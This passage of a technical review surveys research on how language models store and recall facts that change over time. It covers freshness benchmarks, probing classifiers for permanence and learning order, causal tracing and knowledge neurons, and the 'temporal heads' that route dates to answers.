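Scores have risen since DyKnow, but changing facts remain harder. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested several late-2025 models without internet access on FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers its maintainers update. GPT-5.2 answered 72.2 per cent of all the questions correctly, but only 47.4 per cent of the 154 with fast-changing answers. The corresponding scores were 74.3 and 46.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 70.8 and 42.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This implies that GPT-5.2 got about 81 per cent of the other questions right. Those questions include slowly changing facts and false premises, so the gap isn't a clean comparison between changing and lasting facts.

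A correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, which they expected to be outside the models' training data, and GPT-5.2 still got 21.5 per cent right. Asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models correctly named the CIA, apparently because it has a history of such operations. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, a 2026 study of how models use search results, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, although the questions were about changes after the latest training cutoff reported for any model tested.

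When a model can search, such tests show even less about what its weights store. GPT-5.2's score on the same 200 news questions rose from 21.5 to 90 per cent when it used OpenAI's search service. Someone who tried only the product with search could easily conclude that the model had stored the news in its weights.

### Why an answer is out of date

When a model without search names a former office holder as the current one, its training data may have ended before the change. Cutoff estimates can help judge how likely this is, but can't establish it for a single fact. Claude Sonnet 4's middling score for 2023 and 2024 suggests it had learned about some events from those years but not others.

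The data may also have contained both names, with the old one appearing more often. Checking this would require counting the relevant sentences in the training text, which the developers of leading models don't publish. Model size may matter as well. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family gave up-to-date answers more often than smaller ones, and conjectured that the larger models' training data covered more recent information.

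Finally, the model may have stored the new name and failed to recall it. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's administrative reform, cites an experiment on four open models in which the earlier holder of a post scored higher than the later one in 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the changes tested, even though the later name was recoverable. Adding one line with the date to the prompt restored the later name in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. The date doesn't supply the name, so missing data can't explain the cases it fixed. Another benchmark, evolveQA, produced similar evidence with technical and health reports. According to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), models often wrote an outdated answer to an open question but picked the current one from a list.

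DyKnow tested two versions of Llama 3, and the results also fit this explanation. The instruction-tuned version, which Meta built from the base model, gave less than half as many outdated answers as the base model. Tuning may have changed which stored answer the model produced, but it may also have taught the model new facts, and the tuned version received a slightly different prompt. Questions alone can't show which of these caused the difference. An uneven mix of dates can also make recall fail, so a single outdated answer may have more than one cause.

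### Asking which answers will last

Even a model with outdated answers might be able to identify which of them are likely to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina et al., 2025) tested this with EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Trained linguists labelled each question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it can change. The researchers showed 12 models ten examples, then asked them whether each test question was evergreen, yes or no. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.637, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. Two versions of Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 did worse than guessing.

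A small classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained on the questions and their labels got the best score, 0.906, without having to answer any of the questions. It could learn that questions about a "current minister" tend to be mutable without information about who the minister is, and a large language model could do the same. Success on this task therefore shows that a model has learned which kinds of thing change, but not that its memory of a particular minister is marked as temporary.

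If a model labeled facts as lasting or changeable, the label might show up in how uncertain its answers are. Pletenev and colleagues measured the uncertainty of 11 models on 200 evergreen and 200 mutable questions and found that it correlated only weakly with the type of question, between 0.17 and 0.35. Fierro and colleagues also found differences in confidence between changeable and unchanging facts. But a model can be uncertain for many other reasons, such as an obscure subject, so uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a fact will last.

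A yes or no answer also doesn't show how soon a fact will change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Without examples in the prompt, six open models chose the exact class for 29 to 40 per cent of questions and came within one class for 60 to 76 per cent. The reference labels were the majority answers of another model, Llama 3.3 70B. People who checked a sample of these labels agreed exactly with 76 per cent of them.

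For 1,121 of the questions, the right class depended on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but stays the same for years between them, so a single lifespan stored with that fact would sometimes be wrong.

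## What probes read from activations about permanence and learning order

A model that can't name a team's current head coach may still have learned that head coaches change jobs, so its answers don't show everything it has learned about time. Researchers look for the rest in its activations, mainly with probes, which are small classifiers they train on the activations while keeping the model's weights fixed.

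### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations distinguish changeable facts from unchanging ones. She runs thousands of sentences such as "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" through the model, saves one activation h for each, and labels it 1 for changeable or 0 for unchanging. A linear probe estimates the probability of label 1 as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. If the probe succeeds, w is a direction in the space of activations along which the two groups separate.

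In a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe has over 4,000 weights to adjust and can succeed without detecting the property being tested. If "plays for" occurs in both the training and test sentences, the probe only has to recognize that relation and repeat its label. A fair test therefore uses relations that were absent from the probe's training sentences. If the probe predicts a property of a name, such as when the model learned it, the test should use new names instead.

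Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 60 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it instead scores 93 per cent on the random labels, it can memorize almost any labelling, so its 95 per cent on the real labels is little evidence that the activations encode them.

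Accuracy also doesn't show how much training a probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Each label in the first block takes one bit if there are two possible labels. After each block, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and each label in the next block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If p is 99 per cent, the label takes about 0.01 bits. The total is small if the probe can learn the property from a few examples.

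### The MuLan experiments

Fierro and colleagues used both checks in *MULAN*. Their dataset has 35 relations and about 47,000 queries, each combining a relation with a well-known subject. They tested six seven-billion-parameter models from 2023: LLaMA, Llama 2, Falcon and an instruction-tuned version of each. They used the unchanging relations with several answers, such as a country's neighbours, as the control group for the changeable ones.

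They first compared confidence, meaning the probability a model gave to the first token of its answer. Across the six models, it averaged 0.57 for unchanging relations with one answer, 0.49 for those with several, and 0.39 for changeable relations. The gap between the one-answer and changeable relations was widest in Llama 2, at 0.55 against 0.28, and narrowest in its chat version, at 0.88 against 0.79.

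These gaps may only reflect how hard the questions were. There are few continents to choose from, but many people who could be a town's head of government. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the right answer, Llama 2 scored 93 for continents and 3 for heads of government.

Fierro and colleagues wrote each triple as a full sentence, including the object, and gave the probes the last layer's activation at the last token. They trained each probe on three changeable and three unchanging relations, then tested it on relations outside the training and validation sets. Accuracy was about 0.85 to 0.89 when the unchanging relations had one answer and 0.74 to 0.88 when they had several. The classifier trained only on the words of the templates had scored 0.64 and 0.60.

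The description lengths support the same conclusion. The one-answer comparison had 6,230 training labels, which would take 6,230 bits to encode without a probe. With a probe on LLaMA's activations, they took 610 bits. When Fierro and colleagues assigned the labels to relations at random, they took 4,880 bits, so the true grouping was much easier to learn.

The control was less convincing for Alpaca, the tuned version of LLaMA, in the several-answer comparison. Random labels took only 901 of a possible 6,820 bits to encode, against 453 for the real ones. With just six relations to label, a probe that can tell them apart can also learn a random grouping quickly. Control tasks assume that activations contain nothing that would help a probe predict random labels, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes.

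The probes could also have relied on how famous the subject was. The subjects of unchanging relations had pages in 87 to 103 language editions of Wikipedia on average, compared with 65 for the subjects of changeable ones. To test this, Fierro and colleagues sorted the test facts into ten bins by page count. The third-lowest bin contained 964 unchanging one-answer facts and 840 changeable ones. Labelling every fact in that bin changeable because its subject was obscure would have been right 46 per cent of the time, while the probes were right about 85 to 95 per cent of the time. In the second-highest bin, the probes were still right 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Fame is therefore unlikely to explain their accuracy, although page counts only roughly indicate how often a fact occurs in the training text.

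### Relation type and object type

A probe could also have learned to recognize people. The object is a person in seven of the 13 changeable relations, including head coach, chairperson and unmarried partner. Among the 22 unchanging relations, only "named after" often has a person as its object. In the probes' training data, two of the three changeable relations had people as objects and none of the unchanging ones did, so a probe could easily have learned the rule "the sentence ends with a person". The template classifier can't rule this out because its input didn't include the objects.

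The one-answer test had eight changeable and seven unchanging relations. Calling a relation changeable whenever its object is a person gets four of the eight right, and six or seven of the seven, depending on whether the object of "named after" counts as a person. That is an accuracy of 67 or 73 per cent, which is better than the template classifier. In the several-answer test, the same rule gets nine of 13 relations right, or 69 per cent, and Llama 2 Chat's probe was only slightly better at 74 per cent. Object type could therefore account for much of the success in this weakest case, but in the one-answer test the probes beat the rule by at least 12 points.

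Some of the unseen relations also resembled relations in the training set. "Officeholder" and "director" are similar to "head of government", and "location of formation" is similar to "place of birth". *Time is Not a Label* (2026) shows how much this kind of similarity can help. It describes a system that uses a text embedding of a relation's name, a vector that represents the name's meaning, to estimate how quickly the relation changes. After training on records of political events, without labels marking relations as static or dynamic, the system also gave plausible estimates for relations that were not in its training data.

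This is only partly an objection to MuLan. Permanence depends largely on the kind of question, so a model that represents the meaning of "head coach" has information about permanence even without a separate feature for it. But this information is about the relation, not the model's memory of a particular coach.

MuLan's labels have the same limitation, because every fact takes the label of its relation. Pletenev and colleagues point out that twin towns can change, though MuLan lists them as unchanging, along with company headquarters and citizenship. A classifier based on MuLan scored only 0.340 on Pletenev and colleagues' EverGreenQA questions, against 0.637 for random guessing. Their own classifier's mistakes show what relation labels leave out. For example, questions about a person's life have lasting answers if the person has died, so the classifier would need to know whether the person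 is alive.

A stricter probe would compare facts with the same relation and the same type of object, such as the last employers of dead people and the current employers of living ones. It would have to control for fame and for signs of the person's era, since activations could also encode when the person lived. MuLan didn't include this comparison.

### Changing answers through the prompt

Fierro and colleagues also asked whether changeable facts are easier to update. They wrote prompts that began with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact and then the query, and did not change the weights. They used only facts that the model had answered correctly and with high confidence, and chose the replacement from correct answers to the same relation. They counted an update as successful if the model's answer exactly matched the replacement.

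| Model | Unchanging, one answer (%) | Unchanging, several answers (%) | Changeable (%) | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 72 | 65 | 59 | 177 |
| Alpaca | 73 | 86 | 85 | 406 |
| Llama 2 | 57 | 65 | 73 | 182 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 40 | 39 | 53 | 2,138 |
| Falcon | 45 | 38 | 61 | 136 |
| Falcon Instruct | 30 | 33 | 53 | 583 |

Changeable facts were the easiest to update in four of the six models. In LLaMA they were the hardest, and in Alpaca they were about as easy as unchanging facts with several answers. The samples for LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon contained only about 45 to 60 facts of each kind, so differences of about ten points could be chance. The larger samples for Llama 2 Chat and Falcon Instruct provide the best evidence that changeable facts were easier to update.

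The test measures how readily a model follows a prompt that contradicts its memory. A model might follow a prompt about a new coach more readily than one about a new birthplace because its training text contains many stories about new coaches. Fierro and colleagues mention object type as another possible influence. The test didn't change the weights, so it doesn't show that a developer could rewrite a changeable fact there more easily, or with less effect on other facts.

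### When a model learned a name

MuLan compares facts that differ in permanence, without controlling when the models learned them. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) controlled when the model learned each fact but didn't compare facts by permanence. They took records of 16,000 historical figures and replaced each name with an invented one, such as a random string of letters or "prickly cyan mouse", that couldn't have appeared in the model's earlier training. They divided the names into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group at a time, with five passes through each group's questions and answers.

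They then asked the model questions in a new form, such as what a name meant, and averaged the activations for each group. Projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. Four separate runs, with different names and questions, produced nearly parallel lines.

The researchers then trained probes on 80 per cent of the names and tested them on the other 20 per cent. The probes distinguished names from the first and last stages with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels.

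In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in only two stages and fine-tuned it to identify which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8 per cent of the names left out of this fine-tuning, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model itself can therefore use the information after suitable training, though they don't claim that it does so in ordinary use.

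The signal faded when they trained the six-stage model for another 30 epochs (passes through the data) with all the groups mixed. For the random strings, accuracy at telling the first stage from the last fell to about 63 per cent, with most of the drop in the first few epochs. The mixed training did not reward the model for preserving the original order, but the signal didn't disappear completely.

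These results can't reflect differences in how long the facts would last, because each stage contained the same kinds of facts about past lives, such as birth dates, nationalities and occupations. Training again on an old group also moved its average to the "most recent" end of the line, although nothing about those people had changed.

The direction may also encode more than training order. Training one group for 15 epochs instead of five moved that group towards the recent end. A line drawn from names the model had never seen to names it had seen also put the groups in the right order, so the direction may partly reflect familiarity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested simpler explanations by matching the groups on measures such as the size of the activations and the model's confidence. At most token positions, matching reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at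 random.

One of the paper's smaller experiments matters more for telling old and new facts apart. Every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each, so the model might learn someone's birth date early and their occupation late. Probes correctly identified which stage a training question came from only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed the signal entirely. The strong result is about names. If a model learned about Ronaldo's move to Juventus years after it learned his birthplace, telling the older fact from the newer one would require a signal for each individual fact, and that signal was weak.

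### Learning order in ordinary training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the main result on three small Qwen2.5 models and reached about 85 per cent with a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. All of these runs used fine-tuning in separate stages, so the training order was more clearly separated than in most models' main training.

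Ordinary training leaves traces of the order of the training data. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, a blog post by a co-author of a 2025 study, describes a test that correlates this order with the probabilities the model gives to the data. The correlation can reveal whether one model derives from another. However, developers usually lower the learning rate, which scales each weight update, as training goes on, so later documents also make smaller changes to the weights.

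*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) separated these influences in OLMo 2, an open model, by inserting documents at different points in training and following their effects. By the end of training, early documents retained 21 per cent of their peak effect and late ones retained 82 per cent. Yet documents from most of the run were about equally detectable in the finished model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) also found that how well a finished model retains a batch of text depends on when it was trained on that batch, and that the optimizer settings predict this pattern. *Fresh in Memory* kept the learning rate constant, so the signal it found might look different in a normally trained model.

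Permanence and learning order may also be related in ordinary training. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) scored test items by how much their probabilities varied between models trained on web text from different years. Models did about equally well on high- and low-variation items early in training, but improved faster on high-variation items later. A probe for changeability could therefore partly detect late learning, even if the developers shuffled the training text. However, web text from different years can also vary because a topic became more popular, even if the facts about it stayed the same.

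### Probes on newer models

No one seems to have repeated MuLan's probe experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest successor, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes to detect whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff. They used six models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024 and 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. All four relations can change, so the probes couldn't succeed just by telling changeable relations, such as head coach, from permanent ones, such as birthplace.

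The questions named a year, which the probes could use as a shortcut. If a model's training ended in 2022, a question about 2025 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015 is. When Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after the cutoff, the probes scored 0.83 to 0.95, about 0.07 lower on average than without that restriction. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

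A model's weights can't record a change that nobody had announced when its training text ended. The probes must therefore use something that correlates with later change, perhaps the type of post or how long the holder had been in it. If so, they detect something close to an expected lifespan, which would be more specific than MuLan's yes-or-no distinction. Relation type could still contribute, because coaches change more often than owners.

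Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probes detect what each model has stored. To test this, they gave pairs of models identical prompts about changes that fell between the two models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the probes disagreed only because they had learned different cutoffs.

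Newer models also have features for particular periods. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) examined three small models, including Qwen3 4B. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer using many more units, few of which are active at once, so that each is easier to interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, some units responded to people, places and events from certain years but not to timeless words, and one responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Such features could help a model connect an answer with a period, but they don't indicate whether the answer will last.

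### Two views of time awareness

Dhingra and colleagues concluded from wrong answers on TempLAMA that language models lack awareness of time. Fierro and colleagues reply that the models' activations contain this awareness, even if prompting doesn't reveal it. The two results are compatible, because TempLAMA tests whether models know when a fact is true, while MuLan tests whether they distinguish facts that can change from those that can't.

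The model activations in MuLan clearly contain information that correlates with a fact's changeability. The template words and the subject's fame don't explain this correlation well, while the relation's meaning and the object's type explain more of it. The evidence therefore better supports the idea that models encode which kinds of fact tend to change than the idea that they label each fact individually.

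It is less clear whether models leave this information unused. Pletenev and colleagues gave GPT-4o 400 questions through its web interface and recorded when it chose to search. Its choices correlated at 0.66 or more with whether the answer could change, and at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty they tried. This suggests that the system responds to whether an answer can change, at least when deciding whether to search. It could be responding only to the wording of the question, or OpenAI could have trained it to search for certain topics.

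A probe can't settle the question because it shows only that information is present. In *When and How Long?* (2026), a probe could recover the day of the year from a model's activations during calendar arithmetic, but removing the direction the probe used didn't change the model's answers.

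## Where a fact and its date are used inside the network

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. To find out which information it uses, researchers change something inside the model while it processes a prompt and check whether its answer changes. Researchers have mostly used these experiments to find where a model recalls a fact. In a few recent ones, they put a year in the prompt and study how it affects whether the model gives an old answer or a new one.

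### Removing an activation or swapping it

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component. A researcher runs the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", sets the output of one attention head or MLP layer to zero, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Real Madrid" falls, the component probably helped produce the answer. The test can understate a component's importance, because another component may make up for the missing one. It can also overstate that importance if later layers fail only because they never received a zero from that component during training.

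Activation patching avoids the artificial zero by using an activation from another run. The researcher saves the vector at "Ronaldo" while the model processes the 2010 prompt. She then runs the same prompt with 2020 as the year and replaces the vector at the same token and layer with the saved one. If the model now gives Real Madrid a higher probability than Juventus, the saved vector contained something about 2010 that later layers use.

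Causal tracing is a version of patching in which the second run is a damaged copy of the first. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the right next word is "Seattle". The method has three steps:

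1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save all its activations, one vector for each token at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, the Space Needle, before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual variation in token vectors. The model loses much of its information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
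3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, such as the one for the subject's last token in layer 15. The later layers continue from this mixture of clean and corrupted vectors. The researchers repeat this step for each token and layer.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. Then

total effect = clean − corrupted = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

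indirect effect = restored − corrupted = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

In this invented case, one vector repairs half of the damage.

### Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. This early effect at the subject was a new finding. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

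A vector in layer 15 contains contributions from every layer below it, so this result doesn't show which component is responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

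They then restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors restored at the lowest layers lost their effect, but those restored at higher layers kept most of theirs. We would expect this if the middle MLP layers retrieve the fact, because a vector restored below them still has to pass through them, whereas one restored above them already contains their results. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

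From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject while it processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The three-stage account of recall, published a year later, is broadly similar. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

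Causal tracing finds the activations that help restore an answer. It doesn't examine the weights, so the claim that those layers store the fact is an inference. The averages also pool all 1,000 statements, and the method treats each as having one right answer with no date, so the averages can't show whether Ronaldo's birthplace and his club depend on different layers.

### Knowledge neurons

Others have looked for something much smaller than a layer. An MLP layer contains thousands of units, often called neurons, whose activations are the coefficients in the key-value formula. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. For a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave the model a sentence with "Dublin" missing and scored each neuron by

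score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its slope. They approximated the integral in 20 steps, raising the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value. If only this neuron changes, the integral works out to P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the answer would lose if someone ablated the neuron.

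A neuron could also score highly because of grammar or a particular phrase. To filter out such cases, Dai and colleagues scored the neurons on several wordings of each fact, about nine on average, and kept those that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. They had adjusted the filter for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the small number partly reflects that choice.

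Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Taken at face value, this suggests that a person's employer could be updated without affecting the birthplace, since the two facts would have almost no neurons in common.

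However, these neurons account for only part of the recall. A 29 per cent reduction would lower an answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.36, and it may well still be the most likely answer. Most of what produces the answer must be elsewhere, and the neurons' small overlap doesn't show how much of the rest is shared.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, object to the whole interpretation. They applied the same search to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. They argue that the method hasn't found a store of facts, since it finds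 a neuron for the plural as readily as one for the capital of Ireland. They think MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words follow which.

They also tested edits to MLP weights made with the method of Meng and colleagues. An edit that makes a model give Rome as Canada's capital should also make it produce the reverse statement, that Rome is the capital of Canada, and an edit about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". The edits often failed both tests.

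These results are strong evidence against a separate store for facts. They are weaker evidence that facts are stored outside the MLP layers, because a network could handle grammar and facts with the same machinery, a possibility that Niu and colleagues raise. A model that fails to reverse a statement might only be storing the two directions separately. Some of the neurons also respond to more than the co-occurrence of two names. Dai and colleagues measured an average activation of 6.36 for a sentence that calls Dublin the capital of Ireland, compared with 1.27 for one that calls it an iconic destination in Ireland.

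The dispute over the word "knowledge" matters little for the question of permanence, because a neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" after text about Ireland's capital without any information about how long Dublin will remain the capital.

### One fact, three traced layers

If a fact has a definite location, different wordings of it should lead to the same place. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a graphical tool for trying out tracing and editing. They used it to test this prediction on GPT-2 XL, choosing wordings that the model completed correctly and recording the layer causal tracing picked out for each.

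| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

Three wordings of one fact are enough to show that tracing doesn't always return the same layer, but not how often the layer moves or how far, and a few hand-picked prompts may not be typical. Benz and colleagues found similar patterns for other facts, but they call for a much deeper investigation before drawing firm conclusions. Some of the movement could also be chance. The noise in a corrupted run is random, and if several neighbouring layers have nearly equal effects, a small disturbance can change which one has the largest effect.

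The examples fit the average result of Meng and colleagues. All five layers lie in the middle region that they identified, and an average over 1,000 statements can peak at layer 15 even if single statements peak at 12 or 20. The average peak therefore doesn't give the location of every fact. Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers for most facts, which is another reason not to expect a single location.

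The model may also compute its answer differently for each wording. With the two Space Needle prompts in the table, "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely words at layers 2 and 3, well before the traced layer. Benz and colleagues attribute this to a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" earlier in the sentence, the early signal disappeared, but the traced layer was still 14. Some of what looks like recall about the Space Needle can therefore come from another word in the prompt.

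Whether the traced layer is at least the best one to edit is a separate question, which only editing experiments can answer.

### Temporal heads

The prompts so far contained no dates. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added dates to find out which components a model uses for dated facts but not for timeless ones. The group, largely the same one that built CHROKNOWLEDGE, studied three small chat models: Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini.

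They searched for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that reproduces a particular behaviour. The candidates were the attention heads and the MLP layers, with each MLP layer counted as a single component. For a prompt such as "In 2009, the president of South Korea was", they used the same question about a different year, with a different right answer, as the contrast. The score of a connection e is

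S(e) = log p(right answer) − log p(right answer without e)

The connections were ranked partly by integrated gradients, the kind of calculation used to find knowledge neurons, and those scoring 0.1 or less were discarded. If the scores use natural logarithms, a score of 0.1 means that removing the connection cuts the probability by about 10 per cent.

Park and colleagues built circuits for eight subjects, including David Beckham's team and Chrysler's chief executive, in each of the years 1999, 2004 and 2009. They built others for four kinds of timeless fact, such as the colour inside a fruit and the number of sides of a shape. In Llama 2, two attention heads, in layers 15 and 18, appeared in almost all the dated circuits and in none of the timeless ones. Qwen1.5 and Phi-3-mini had one such head each. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads. They found no head that appeared only in the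 timeless circuits, and most MLP layers appeared in both kinds.

This is the most direct evidence so far that lasting and changing facts share their storage, but it is coarse, because a whole MLP layer counts as shared even if the two kinds of fact use different neurons in it. The circuits are also incomplete, so either kind could be missing components that matter. On a scale where 100 means that a circuit does at least as well as the full model, Llama 2's circuits for dated facts averaged 55 and its circuits for timeless facts averaged 67.

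To check that the temporal heads matter, the researchers set the heads' output to zero and measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer among a list of candidates, such as everyone who was president during the period. The scores below are averages of these probabilities, not the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts, before and after (%) | Timeless facts, before and after (%) |
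|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

When the heads were removed, Llama 2 more often ranked an answer from the wrong year, such as a different South Korean president, above the correct one. The size of the effect varied from year to year. Scores on TriviaQA, a general quiz dataset, fell by 0.6 points or less.

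The averages hide large differences between topics. Phi-3-mini has the biggest fall in the table, but almost all of it comes from questions about countries' defence budgets, where the score dropped from 73.7 to 11.5. Without that topic, its average would have gone from 29.1 to 28.4. The starting score of 73.7 is odd, since the two larger models scored below 14 on the same questions. In Llama 2, nearly half of the fall comes from questions about each year's most successful film. Scores on sports teams, the topic closest to Ronaldo's club, changed by less than two points in every model. Removing a temporal head therefore damages some dated facts and leaves others almost intact. The evidence of damage is more convincing in Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, where scores on presidents, chief executives and films all fell.

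The comparison with timeless facts also has a weakness. Park and colleagues picked heads that were absent from the timeless circuits, so it isn't surprising that the model could still recall timeless facts without them. More importantly, the timeless prompts gave no year. A head that copies information about the year would have nothing to copy in a question about a fruit's colour, whether or not the model treats that colour as permanent. A fairer control would be a question about a permanent fact that includes a date, such as where Ronaldo's birthplace was in 2010.

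Other tests do support a link with time. The heads played no part in timeless facts that involve numbers, such as Roman numerals, so they don't respond to just any number. They appeared again, though more weakly, when the prompt contained a phrase about the year of the Athens Olympics instead of "In 2004". Park and colleagues also took a head's activation from prompts the model answered correctly and added it at the date in prompts the model got wrong. In one example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to the correct Dmitry Medvedev. Of the heads they tried, the layer-18 head in Llama 2 corrected the most answers.

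### Two routes from the year to the answer

Park and colleagues also ran causal traces on dated prompts about Lionel Messi's team. Restoring the subject together with the year helped most, especially between about layers 10 and 20, which suggested that the model combines the two early on. Niwa and colleagues tested this idea more thoroughly on four newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning.

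The study's prompts came from TempLAMA. Each gave five completed examples about other subjects, followed by an incomplete sentence of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The study kept a fact only if the right answer changed over time and the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers. It therefore included only facts for which the model already used the year successfully, so the results describe how a model selects an answer by date when it succeeds, but can't explain why it so often fails.

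The first experiment blocked attention between the year and other parts of the prompt, nine neighbouring layers at a time. Stopping the subject's tokens from receiving information about the year lowered the probability of the right answer most in the early to middle layers. Stopping the last token from receiving it mattered from the middle layers onwards. Stopping the words of the relation, such as "played", from receiving it made little difference. The year thus reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject and one directly to the last token.

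Niwa and colleagues studied the route through the subject by taking the vector at the subject's last token in a run with one year and patching it into a run with another. Based on their results, putting the 2010 vector for Ronaldo into the 2020 prompt would raise the score of Real Madrid and lower that of Juventus. The average score of the subject's answers from other years hardly changed, so the year shifts the subject's vector towards the answer for that year rather than just making all of a player's clubs more likely.

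A simpler explanation is that "2010" may add the same vector to every name, giving a general signal for the period that later layers combine with their information about the player. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between other subjects' vectors for the same two years and added that average to the original subject's vector. If the general signal were enough, this would work as well as using the subject's real 2010 vector.

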